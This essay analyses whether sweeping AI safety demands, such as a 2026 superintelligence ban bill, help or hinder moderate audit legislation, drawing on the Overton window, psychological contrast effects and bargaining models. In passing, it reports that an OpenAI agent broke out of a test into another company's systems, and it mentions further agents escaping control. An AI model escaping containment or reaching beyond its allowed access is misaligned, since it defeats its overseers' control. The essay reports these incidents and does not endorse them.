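# Whether unattainable AI safety standards change which policies are acceptable

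## The question and the proposals it concerns

In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed two very different bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

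Outside audits had a realistic chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo counted them among the ideas that both the large developers and safety advocates already backed, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The proposed ban on superintelligence was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

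The question is whether a bill like the ban makes a bill like the FRONTIER Act easier or harder to pass. Supporters of far-reaching demands argue that such demands make audits look reasonable and remind everyone how far audits fall short. Critics answer that the demands provoke refusal, discredit moderates by association, or end in harmful half-measures. One early reaction to the ban fits either view. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The ban may have made the Alliance look sensible by comparison, or it may have forced the group to use its statement to distance itself.

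The same question comes up well beyond these two bills. An unattainable standard is a demand that nobody can meet or adopt now, such as a halt to frontier development or a level of security that no company can yet provide. A moderate proposal is a weaker measure with the same aim and a realistic chance of adoption.

### Overton's idea and the tactic that took its name

The usual vocabulary for this dispute comes from Joseph Overton, who worked in the 1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Overton held that politicians can safely back only a limited range of policies at any time, and that the public sets the range. According to The New Republic, he never wrote the idea down. His colleagues named it the Overton window after he died in 2003, and the standard account since then comes from Joseph Lehman, who later became the center's president.

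The window is a range within the possible policies on one issue, ordered by how much government each involves. For schooling, the Mackinac Center puts no government role at one end and compulsory, federally controlled schools at the other. Almost no politician endorses either. The policies that politicians do champion sit next to one another somewhere in between, and a politician who supports one outside that range risks losing the next election. Lehman (2009) allowed for two kinds of politician who do so anyway, the rare leader who can move the range alone and the one who is about to face a very tough campaign. In this account, politicians mostly follow, with society changing first, then politics, then policy. The range can also move back. Federal law once banned alcohol, which virtually no American politician would propose today.

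Overton devised the model to answer donors who wondered why they should fund a think tank that has no vote in the legislature. The Mackinac Center's favourite example is Michigan's schools. Most children there once had to attend the school the government assigned them. The center argued for years that parents should have more options, and the state eventually let pupils cross district lines and allowed charter schools. This is the center's account of its own success, so it deserves some scepticism. The journalist Laura Marsh, who has written about Overton, told the radio programme On the Media, in *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, that it would be absurd to credit him alone with these changes, given how many others in Michigan politics wanted them.

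The mechanism is what matters for the AI debate. In this version, an advocate wants the unpopular policy, argues for it openly, and hopes that enough people change their minds. Shifting the range "always involves persuading the people", Lehman wrote in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*.

A second version has become better known. The television host Rachel Maddow explained the window in 2015 as something advocates move by floating "super-extreme positions", which make slightly less extreme ones look moderate. A character in Glenn Beck's 2010 thriller, *The Overton Window*, puts a false extreme at each end so that the middle looks mild. In this version, advocates don't have to persuade anyone that the extreme idea is good, or even want it themselves. Lehman objected to this reading on the same radio programme, saying the window is "not a negotiating technique".

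The two versions are less distinct than Lehman suggests. The New Republic's history of the term credits Overton himself with the view that arguing for an "unthinkable" idea works better than asking for small increments, and describes this as little more than the old bargaining rule that people who ask for a lot get more. Activists also combine the two. Sean McElwee, who popularised the slogan "Abolish ICE" about the US immigration enforcement agency, wanted the agency abolished. He also told On the Media that once abolition became mainstream he would move on to something further left, so that the next proposal down would seem like a compromise. He added that none of this works without an organised movement.

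The writer Matthew Yglesias makes the best-known case against the tactical version, which he calls the "mutant" Overton window, in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*. He accepts that framing effects exist. Joe Biden's 2020 health plan would have looked aggressively liberal in 2012 but looked fairly moderate after Sanders campaigned for single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone. But Yglesias thinks this worked because single-payer is a sound idea. Other countries run such systems, the United States runs one for the elderly, and the obstacles are political.

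Yglesias expects backlash when the extreme idea is a bad one. His main example is "abolish the police". He says the slogan made Democratic leaders want to avoid the whole subject of police reform, and did nothing to make milder reforms look moderate. He also asks readers to consider the tactic when their opponents use it, and whether Donald Trump's harshest rhetoric made his other immigration restrictions seem more reasonable to people who disliked them. He thinks it made them seem worse.

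He also separates framing from legislative bargaining. The sponsor of a housing bill often starts with more than the final law contains, because colleagues raise specific objections and the sponsor makes concessions. This requires colleagues who accept the basic case for more housing, since people who think the idea is stupid do not negotiate.

These examples were chosen to fit an argument. Police reform might have stalled even without the slogan, and nobody can test that. The argument still helps with the AI case because it contains two charges, insincerity and backlash, that apply differently there. The charge of insincerity mostly doesn't apply to the superintelligence ban. Its sponsors presented the ban as something Democrats should make a top priority if they win Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and nothing in their public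 case treats it as a way to make audits look moderate. The warning about backlash applies equally to sincere and tactical demands, as does the hope that a moderate bill will benefit by comparison.

Much depends on whether lawmakers and voters see the ban as more like single-payer health care or abolishing the police. Even for people who support the ban, the comparison with single-payer is imperfect. Yglesias could say that the problems with single-payer were all political, whereas some of the obstacles to strict AI standards are not.

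### Three ways to be out of reach

A standard is technically unattainable when nobody knows how to meet it, as with a model specification (a developer's published statement of how its models should behave) that no model fully follows. It is politically unattainable when those with the power to adopt it are unwilling to, as the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026 was with the superintelligence ban. It is impossible for one actor alone when success depends on others, as when one country tries to keep superintelligence from being built anywhere.

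Persuasion, Overton's remedy, directly addresses only the political obstacle. Voters can make a legislature pass a rule, and might get it to fund research that makes models obey their specifications, but voting alone does not make a model obey. The ban's sponsors accept that American voters also cannot bind China, and their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. Sanders has compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. A proposal can therefore face more than one obstacle, and overcoming one may leave another in place.

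Attainability also changes over time, sometimes quickly. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls that AI safety experts in Berkeley once called a pause nearly impossible, technically and politically. The experts conceded that the public liked the idea when polled, but said people did not care much about it. Around three years later, Elmore cited polls in which Americans ranked AI danger above abortion or guns, and a statement by Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, calling extinction risk from AI an urgent national priority. The White House had also just used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's newest model, which Elmore called a partial pause.

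Elmore is a campaigner describing the progress of her own cause, and the last of these examples was short-lived. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that the administration lifted the controls soon afterwards. A measure can therefore be attainable for only a few weeks.

Technical standards can also become harder to meet over time. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favours mandatory audits, said that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". A rule requiring developers to explain their models' behaviour could be harder to meet next year than it is today.

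### Four outcomes to keep apart

People who say that a radical demand "worked" may mean that the public came to support a policy, that politicians began to propose it, that a government or company adopted it, or that the risk that prompted the demand fell. The Overton window is mainly a theory about how public support for a policy affects whether politicians propose it. Most people who care about AI safety care about whether the risk falls.

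In a September 2026 poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". People can agree with that without supporting a ban, a pause or an audit law. Support from interested parties does not guarantee adoption either. Some developers and some safety advocates backed audits, yet in September Liccardo said he had not seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor.

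On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is a clear success for a moderate proposal if success means adoption, but it is not evidence that the law has reduced risk. The audits will begin no earlier than January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors will check whether each company has complied with its own published safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The law may still reduce risk, either through the audits or because companies fix problems before the audits begin.

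The distinction between changing policy and reducing risk can count against radical demands as well as for them. If a call for a ban led Congress to pass a weak audit law, and that law reduced the pressure for further action, the demand would have changed policy but might not have made people safer. If the call instead led companies to take more care while every bill failed, it would have reduced risk even though it produced no legislation.

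### Why cause is hard to establish

If audit bills advance after someone proposes a ban, the proposal may have had nothing to do with it, because many other events in 2026 could also have changed opinion on AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a marked change in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities. In July OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sanders announced his proposed superintelligence ban on September 3, the same day OpenAI released its Astra model, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out. Nine days later the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centers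 a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure combines worries about superintelligence with worries about electricity bills.

Dates can rule out some explanations, but they can also mislead. Illinois passed its audit law two months before Sanders announced the ban, so the ban cannot have caused it, although earlier calls for a pause might have helped. Saxena traces the FRONTIER Act to a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in early June, although the bill appeared two days after OpenAI's admission and so looks like a response to it.

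The causes of the later changes are harder to separate. By December, three frontier AI bills were under consideration, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The ban, the executives' appeals, further reports of AI agents escaping control, and the election all came between the summer's drafts and December's, and any of them could have contributed.

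The ban and the moderate bills also share causes. Sanders's office cited the recent incidents at length when it announced the ban. That same month, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, citing similar incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A frightening incident can prompt both radical and moderate proposals, which will then increase together even if neither affects the other.

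The Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* contends that Democratic politicians moved on immigration enforcement because of evidence that officials were separating children from their families at the border, and that the slogan "Abolish ICE" was wrongly given the credit. This is compatible with Lehman's account, which lists crises, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, among the things that shift the range of acceptable policies. Survey researchers can separate the effect of an extreme proposal from the effect of events by showing the proposal to a random half of their respondents and comparing the answers. This isolates the effect on public support, but researchers can't run the same experiment on Congress.

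## How an unreachable demand could help or hurt a moderate one

Nobody can run that experiment on Congress, so much of the dispute rests on theory. Psychologists model how an extreme option changes how people see a milder one, while economists and political scientists model how an extreme opening demand changes the deal that follows. In both kinds of model, the same demand can help or hurt a moderate proposal, and the models are useful mainly for showing what the result depends on.

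### Contrast

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge a thing partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest examples they have in mind. This is the range principle:

perceived position = (x − min) / (max − min)

Suppose voters score AI policies by strictness, and give no rules a 0, an audit bill a 60, and licensing, under which developers would need a permit, an 80. (The numbers are invented.) The audit bill's perceived position, relative to the strictest option, is 60/80, or 0.75, which is well towards the strict end. If a senator then proposes a ban, which voters score at 120, the same audit bill moves to 60/120, or 0.50, and becomes the middle option.

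A proposal can look more moderate without winning more support. If the audit bill's rival is a set of voluntary commitments at 20, a voter who likes whatever is in the middle can't choose at first, because the two options sit at 0.25 and 0.75, equally far from 0.50. Once the ban is proposed, they sit at 0.17 and 0.50, and this voter picks audits. But a voter who wants a particular policy that scores 40 is still halfway between the two options and has no reason to switch. Contrast should therefore work best on people without firm views, who are probably common on a subject as new as AI audits.

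Parducci explains in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* that the full theory takes a weighted average of this position and the option's rank, which is the share of the other options that fall below it. If the options are audits, licensing and no rules, half of the other options are milder than audits. Adding the ban cuts that share to a third, and adding a second ban bill cuts it to a quarter without changing the range. The number of radical proposals therefore matters as well as how radical they are.

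In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) compared six theories of this kind by asking people how satisfied they would be with various salaries. Only Parducci's accounted for all the results. But salaries are already numbers, and policies are not. The theory applies to AI policy only if voters see audits and a ban as different amounts of the same thing. If they think of audits as paperwork and a ban as stopping a technology, the ban may have no effect on how they judge the audit bill.

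Voters also already have a scale for judging policies. Birnbaum and Rouvere describe an older study in which children of about ten put middle age at 36, while people in their seventies put it at 49. Someone who had already heard calls for a pause, at 100, say, would have placed the audit bill at 0.60 before hearing of the ban, so the ban would lower it by only 0.10 rather than 0.25. For someone who had already thought of a ban, nothing would change. By this logic, the first prominent demand for a halt has most of the effect and later ones add less, at least through the range.

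Contrast can also make a moderate policy less satisfying to people who want strict rules. Parducci describes players who win between 1 and 21 cents a turn. If the experimenter replaced half of the top prizes with 30 cents, the players would win more money, but 21 cents would no longer feel like a top prize. The theory predicts that their average satisfaction would fall from 4.5 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. An audit law might similarly disappoint activists who would have celebrated it before anyone proposed a ban.

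*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) offers a formal model of the Overton window. It simulates online arguments in which people face a penalty for voicing a view outside a certain range. The range is fixed in the "hard" version, while in the "soft" version its edges are the most extreme views that a person remembers hearing. Under the soft version, a legislator who remembers nothing stricter than licensing would face a penalty for proposing a pause, but the penalty would vanish once someone else had proposed a ban. The audit bill gains nothing, because it was already inside the range. If legislators behave like this, proposing a ban should lead first to stricter bills, and only indirectly, if at all, to easier passage for mild ones.

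### Assimilation

Assimilation is the reverse effect, in which the audit bill looks more extreme because people connect it with the ban. *Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) offers a theory of when each effect occurs. It proposes that people judge something by forming a picture of it and a standard to compare it with. An extreme example produces assimilation if people include it in the picture, and contrast if they include it in the standard.

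An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, produced both effects. The researchers asked some of 32 students to recall politicians who had been involved in a scandal. Those students then trusted politicians in general less, but trusted three particular politicians more. Recalling a disgraced politician lowers the rating of politicians as a group because he is one of them, but any other individual politician is compared with him and looks more honest.

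Demanding a ban could likewise lower people's opinion of AI regulation in general, or of AI safety groups, while making a specific audit bill look better. Polls about the bill might then move in the opposite direction from polls about regulation or the groups, and people who think the demand helps and people who think it hurts could each cite one of them.

The effect on a particular bill depends on several things. A shared label encourages assimilation. In one experiment that Schwarz and Bless review, people rated two strangers' attractiveness as more alike when the strangers had the same college major, and as less alike when their majors differed. People also rate themselves as more like others when they cooperate with them, and less like them when they compete. The ban would therefore be more likely to hurt an audit bill that Sanders co-sponsored than one whose sponsors opposed him.

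A few words can change whether people group two things together or contrast them. When researchers asked new students to recall an event from the past two years, those who recalled a good event rated their current lives higher than those who recalled a bad one. When the researchers added "that is, before you came to the university", the pattern reversed. On this theory, Steinhauser's call for a more measured approach made contrast more likely because it separated his group from the ban's sponsors.

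Distancing can backfire if the people being disowned are popular. In experiments in *Context effects in political judgement*, German students thought better of a party when a task led them to think of a respected politician as part of it, and worse of it when they thought of him as separate. Moderates who disown Sanders may therefore lose some standing among his admirers.

The distance between the extreme demand and the moderate one also matters. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, Sherif, Taub and Hovland had six students lift weights of 55 to 141 grams and rate them from 1 to 6. Before each one, the students lifted a reference weight they were told to call a 6. When the reference weighed 141 grams, the students rated the series as heavier than they had without it. When it weighed far more, up to 347 grams, they rated the series as lighter. By analogy,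 a licensing bill could make audits look stricter, while a ban could make them look milder. The second result was partly built into the experiment, since anyone who calls 347 grams a 6 has to rate 141 grams lower. No one knows how far apart two AI policies must be to count as distant.

Schwarz and Bless describe a study in which people rated a face more favourably after seeing a less attractive one, but less favourably when the two appeared side by side. Similarly, a news story that covers both bills could hurt the audit bill, while separate stories weeks apart could help it.

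These conditions conflict for the two bills in Congress. The bills have different sponsors and are far apart, which favours contrast, but they also share a subject and compete for the same news coverage, which favours assimilation. Theory alone can't determine the net effect, so the contrast effects measured in survey experiments matter. Both effects should shrink as people learn more, because a single vivid example matters less when people know many. Schwarz and Bless cite an election survey in which earlier questions influenced later answers less and less as the vote approached.

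### Opening demands and the risk of refusal

Passing a law also takes agreement among people who want different things. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to no agreement. Each party's limit is the worst agreement it would accept.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon gives a simple example in which two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 on average, so neither side should accept less than $30. In whole dollars, every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 is better than fighting for both sides. If fighting cost more, this range would be wider.

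Suppose advocates of AI rules are negotiating with opponents over how strict a law should be. The advocates prefer a stricter law, and having no law is worth 0 to them. The opponents open with a strictness of 10, the advocates open with a demand, d, and any deal splits the difference, at (d + 10)/2. The two sides always reach a deal if d is 40 or less. Above 40, the chance of a deal is (120 − d)/80, which falls to zero at 120. The expected result is the strictness of the deal multiplied by the chance of reaching it. These numbers are also invented.

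| Opening demand | Settlement if there is a deal | Chance of a deal | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| 55 | 32.5 | 81% | 26.4 |
| 70 | 40 | 63% | 25 |
| 100 | 55 | 25% | 13.8 |

The best opening demand is 55, which carries some risk of failure. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the same trade-off for the side making the offer. A state that offers its rival more is less likely to face a war but keeps less for itself, and its best offer usually carries some risk of refusal. In this example, though, an opening of 55 adds only 1.4 to the safe result, while an opening of 100 loses almost half of it. Measured impasse rates would show whether real negotiators face a similar curve.

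The answer changes if the advocates lose something when no law passes. Suppose they lose 15, perhaps because an accident becomes more likely. Their best opening demand falls back to 40, and the expected result of opening at 100 drops from 13.8 to 2.5. This is awkward for people who think unregulated AI could be catastrophic, because they have the most to lose from a stalemate and so the most reason to ask for something their opponents will accept. They can answer that a weak law would leave the danger almost as large, in which case they lose little if it fails.

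A stalemate can also hurt the opponents. If AI companies feared a patchwork of state laws enough to accept any demand up to 60, and the chance of a deal fell at the same rate after that, the best opening demand would rise to 65 and the expected result to about 35. If Congress's failure left in force strong state laws that a federal law would have replaced, the advocates would gain something even without a deal, so they could ask for more.

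The calculation assumes that the advocates will trade their demand down, but some people won't. Suppose a group sincerely believes that any law scoring below 50 is useless. An opening demand of 90 would have produced a settlement of 50, with a 37.5% chance of a deal. If the opponents care only about the final terms, a flat demand for 50 has the same chance. A sincere minimum above 65 has no chance, since even the largest demand in the model leads to a settlement no stricter than that. A group that sincerely needs 100 therefore gets nothing, while one that opens at 100 as a tactic gets 55 a quarter of the time.

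Powell describes how war became more likely in 1939 as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims, because the most that Britain would concede was less than Hitler wanted. Clearer communication doesn't produce a deal when there are no terms both sides would accept.

A ban may be easier to compromise on than it looks. Fearon doubts that many disputes are all-or-nothing, since the parties can usually offer money, bring in other issues or take turns. He concedes that such solutions are often politically impossible, as in 1870, when nobody could have proposed that two rival princes alternate on the Spanish throne. Legislators could compromise on a superintelligence ban by giving it an end date, or by having it start only when models reach a set level of ability, though its supporters might no longer regard the result as a ban.

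### When different groups make the demands

In the bargaining model, the person who opens at 100 also settles for 55. That part of the model fits Congress badly, because Sanders and Casar wrote the ban while other members wrote the FRONTIER Act, so an AI company that accepts audits has no assurance that the calls for a ban will stop.

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models a moderate, cooperative activist group and a radical, confrontational one as separate players. Two companies compete to work with the cooperative group, which can take on only one of them, and the confrontational group then attacks the other. The more an attack would hurt, the more each company will concede to the cooperative group in return for protection. In an accompanying online experiment, companies' offers rose with the threatened harm, and donors moved money from the cooperative group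 to the confrontational one to take advantage of this.

This carries over to AI only if the companies fear the ban and the moderates can offer them protection. Few companies had reason to fear a ban while it looked unlikely to pass, although the Democrats' victory in November may have changed that. An audit law could protect them indirectly, by satisfying enough of the public that a ban lost support, but its sponsors can't stop Sanders from pushing for one. Baron and colleagues mention a similar gap in their own material. Working with the animal rights group PETA shielded McDonald's from public disapproval, but not from the more radical Animal Rights Militia, which attacked two McDonald's restaurants in California in 2004.

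### Sincere and tactical demands

People also learn something about a person from what he demands. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory of bargaining on this. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but the limit becomes real if he makes a binding bet that he loses $5,000 if he pays more. Union leaders do something similar when they persuade their members that the company can pay $2, so that the leaders could not accept less even if they wanted to. A politician who promises supporters a ban also gives up some freedom to settle for less.

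Schelling warned that committing to a demand can cause a stalemate if it exceeds what the other side is able to concede. Dutta (2024) turned his idea into a formal model in which each side is penalized for backing down. The two sides agree at once if their demands are compatible. Otherwise, they reach a deal only after delay and painful concessions.

A tactical demand is one whose maker would gladly accept much less. It works only while the other side is unsure of that. In the example above, opponents who know that a demand for 100 comes from someone content with 40 can respond as if the demand were 40 and settle at 25 rather than 55, so the extreme opening gains nothing. Tactical demands can also hurt honest moderates, because if legislators assume that everyone inflates their opening demands, they will treat a request for audits as a request for something weaker.

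Retreating from a demand also makes later claims less credible. Schelling observed that a concession may "mark a prior commitment as a fraud", which is why negotiators look for an excuse that makes the new position seem consistent with the old one. He recommended opening conservatively when the truth is easier to prove than a false position, or when backing down would discredit any later attempt to tell the truth. Safety researchers are often in this position. If they say that only a ban is safe and then welcome audits, listeners may also start to doubt their technical warnings. An extreme demand can damage a relationship even without causing outright disbelief. Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, found that buyers who opened with extreme offers paid less but left sellers less willing to deal with them again.

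A sincere demand has a different problem, since opponents may take it as a guide to what comes next. Powell analyses disputes in which a concession now makes the other side stronger later. Audits could be such a concession if they created a federal office with the staff and evidence to support a later ban. A company that would otherwise accept audits might then oppose them because the ban's sponsors had been open about their goal. A credible promise to stop at audits would solve this, but no Congress can bind the next one.

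Sincerity helps over a longer period. *Tactical Extremism* (Eguia and Giovannoni, 2019) models a party that expects to lose an election and adopts an extreme platform that lowers its chances further. In return, it gains credibility as the party most able to deliver an alternative, which helps it if voters later tire of the existing policy. The tactic lies in the timing, and it works only if the party sticks to its platform.

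The online appendix by Eguia and Giovannoni (2018) gives one example of success and one of failure. Barry Goldwater lost 44 states in 1964 on a platform of small government, which later became standard for Republicans and helped carry Ronald Reagan to the presidency. Britain's Labour Party ran on a hard-left manifesto in 1983 and suffered its most decisive defeat since 1945. The economy then grew strongly under Margaret Thatcher, so the disappointment Labour's left was waiting for didn't come. Reagan had many other things in his favour by 1980, and two cases can't test the theory, but they do show that it depends on the existing policy failing visibly. For the superintelligence ban, that would probably mean a serious AI accident that left voters looking for a politician who had wanted strict rules all along.

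Holding to a demand in order to gain from it after an accident conflicts with using it as an anchor. To gain from the ban in a negotiation, Sanders would have to give most of it up, and he could then no longer gain from it after an accident. He could use the ban as a standard for judging weaker laws whether or not he gave it up. The models' predictions also concern different outcomes, and several models make no predictions about some of them.

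| Model | Public support | Offers from the other side | Risk of impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Rises for the audit bill, mostly among people who favour the middle | No prediction | No prediction |
| Assimilation | Falls for the audit bill | No prediction | No prediction |
| Large opening demand that its maker will trade down | No prediction | Improve | Rises with the demand |
| Large demand known to be tactical | No prediction | No better than for a modest demand | May rise later, as trust falls |
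| Sincere minimum | No prediction | Improve only if the other side can meet it | High, and certain outside the bargaining range |
| Threat from a separate radical group | No clear prediction | Improve for moderates who can offer protection | Falls for those moderates |
| Extreme platform as a long-term investment | Falls for the party now, and rises later if existing policy fails | No prediction | No prediction |

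## Whether an ideal standard helps in choosing among feasible ones

Even if Congress never passes the superintelligence ban, people could use it as an ideal for judging the weaker laws that might pass. Philosophers have long argued about whether ideals help with such judgments, usually taking a perfectly just society as the ideal. Barrett's survey of the debate, *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (2026), distinguishes two possible uses. An ideal might help people judge which of two imperfect options is better, or it might give them a long-term target. The second use matters more for AI, but people usually have the first in mind when they call a bill a step in the right direction.

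### Comparing two options without knowing the best

The economist Amartya Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, argued that comparing two options doesn't require knowing the best one. People can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain. His political example was the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance. He argued that insuring them would make the country more just, even if it remained unjust in many other ways. By the same reasoning, someone can prefer independent audits to voluntary commitments without having a view on a ban.

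Sen also rejected a weaker claim, that an ideal helps because people can rank options by their distance from it. He argued that options fall short in different respects and that the ideal doesn't determine how to weigh them. Suppose one AI bill covers every large developer but has trivial fines, while another has severe fines but covers only two companies. If the ideal is a ban, both fall short, and people can't work out from the ban alone which is closer. To decide, they need a view of how much coverage and fines each reduce risk, and they can then use that view to compare the bills directly, without referring to the ban.

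Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, replied that people who want to make a society more just need both kinds of theory, although she agreed that philosophers should spend less effort on perfect justice. An ideal can at least help people notice options that nobody has proposed, such as a measure missing from every bill before Congress.

### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

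The theorem of the second best, proved by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, makes distance from an ideal look even less useful. An economy reaches its optimum when it meets a set of conditions, such as every price matching the cost of making one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents one condition from being met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, so an economy that meets nine conditions out of ten can be worse off than one that meets eight.

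Take a factory that has no competitors and pollutes a river. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $30 of damage. The keenest buyer would pay $100, and each further unit is worth a dollar less to whoever buys it. The optimum requires both competition, which pushes the price down to the producers' costs, and a pollution tax of $30. (The numbers are invented.)

| Competition | Pollution tax | Units made | Net benefit to society |
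|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | $1,200 |
| Yes | No | 80 | $800 |
| No | Yes | 25 | $938 |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | $1,250 |

The monopolist makes fewer units to keep the price high, which happens to limit the pollution. Competition alone doubles both output and pollution damage, while the tax alone cuts output that was already too low. Either reform alone leaves society hundreds of dollars worse off, but both together leave it $50 better off.

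The theorem shows only that a partial reform can do harm. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* points out that judging whether a particular reform does harm requires specific knowledge of the market and its links to other markets. Likewise, anyone judging whether half of an AI safety plan is better than none has to work out how companies and other governments would respond to that half, rather than check how much of the plan it contains.

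### Dead ends and distant peaks

The philosopher A. John Simmons defended the other use of ideals, as long-term targets, in *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2010). He pictured justice as height in a mountain range. Walkers who only go uphill will end up on top of the nearest hill. To reach the highest peak, they may have to go down first, and they need to know where it is. Similarly, a reform that improves things today can make a larger improvement harder later, and reformers without a long-term target can't tell progress from a dead end. Sen's comparison of two heights doesn't account for how each option affects later reforms.

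Suppose the present situation is worth 40. Step A raises it to 50 but allows no further improvement. Step B lowers it to 35 but makes it possible to reach 90 later. A has the better immediate result, but B is much better overall if reaching 90 is certain and quick.

The choice is harder when the route is uncertain. If p is the chance of completing it, and failure leaves everyone at 35, then B is worth 90p + 35(1 − p), which is more than 50 only if p is above 27%. The threshold is higher if the route takes time. Over ten years, A yields 50 a year, or 500 in all. If the route takes three years, B yields 35 a year until then and can yield 90 a year only for the remaining seven, so p has to be above 39% for B to be better. Even if success is certain, B is worse than A over the ten years if the route takes longer than about seven.

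The philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) imagined a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and can leave each to the market, to officials or to a vote, which gives 81 possible societies. A democratic socialist wants votes on everything except private goods, and scores that society at 100. At present, officials provide public goods and the market handles the rest, which scores 50. Putting public goods to a vote would bring the society closer to the ideal, but the score might fall to 40, because the market would still set incomes and the rich could sway the vote. Having officials set incomes would lead away from the ideal, but might raise the score to 60. Gaus doubted that reformers could ever know such numbers.

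Gaus thought reformers would almost certainly face choices like this in any system with many interacting parts. If the parts didn't affect one another, every step towards the ideal would be an improvement, so there would be no conflict. His main objection is that the 100 is a guess, because nobody has lived in the ideal society or in most of those on the way to it. People who choose 40 over 60 are therefore giving up a fairly reliable gain for an uncertain one, and they will probably change their minds about the ideal as they approach it. In the earlier example, if the peak turned out to be worth 60 rather than 90, step B would need a 60% chance of success rather than 27%.

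Some philosophers reply that reformers can often pursue the ideal while fixing local injustices, since fixing one can help people see what fuller justice would require. The superintelligence ban also requires less foresight than Gaus's ideal society, because it prohibits building one thing and leaves most other institutions alone. But enforcing it worldwide would require inspections on a scale that no government has tried with computing, and Gaus's doubts about foresight apply fully to that effort.

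### Leicht's case against a national pause

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, makes an argument about AI that resembles the factory example. He was responding to an earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop data center construction. He addresses readers who care mainly about catastrophic risk and argues that, given that priority, they should oppose a pause.

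A pause needs both a halt at home and an enforceable treaty abroad to work. Leicht argues that if only the United States stops, chips, money and researchers will move to other countries, where the same work will resume. The world would then lose some lucky features of the present situation: a shortage of computing power that keeps progress gradual, competition among several private companies at the frontier, and democratic control of most of the supply chain. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that refused to sign could become the industry's new home.

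Leicht also expects any pause that passes to be the bad version. A majority for a pause would have to include people worried about jobs, the environment and concentrated wealth, whose lobbies are larger than the safety movement's. Negotiating a treaty takes far longer than passing a domestic halt, and elections would come before the treaty was finished. He predicts that politicians would pass the halt, campaign on it and promise to deal with the rest later. This prediction is as important to his argument as the claim about relocation, and he supports it mostly with how politicians behave in election years.

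Of the two steps, an audit law is A and a national pause is B. Leicht would put B well below 35. If B were worth 10, trying it would make sense only if the chance of a treaty exceeded 50%, and he thinks the chance is low. He also thinks A can lead to further progress. His own plan begins with rules on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblowers, then builds a market of independent assessors, and then adds targeted rules for any failings the assessors find.

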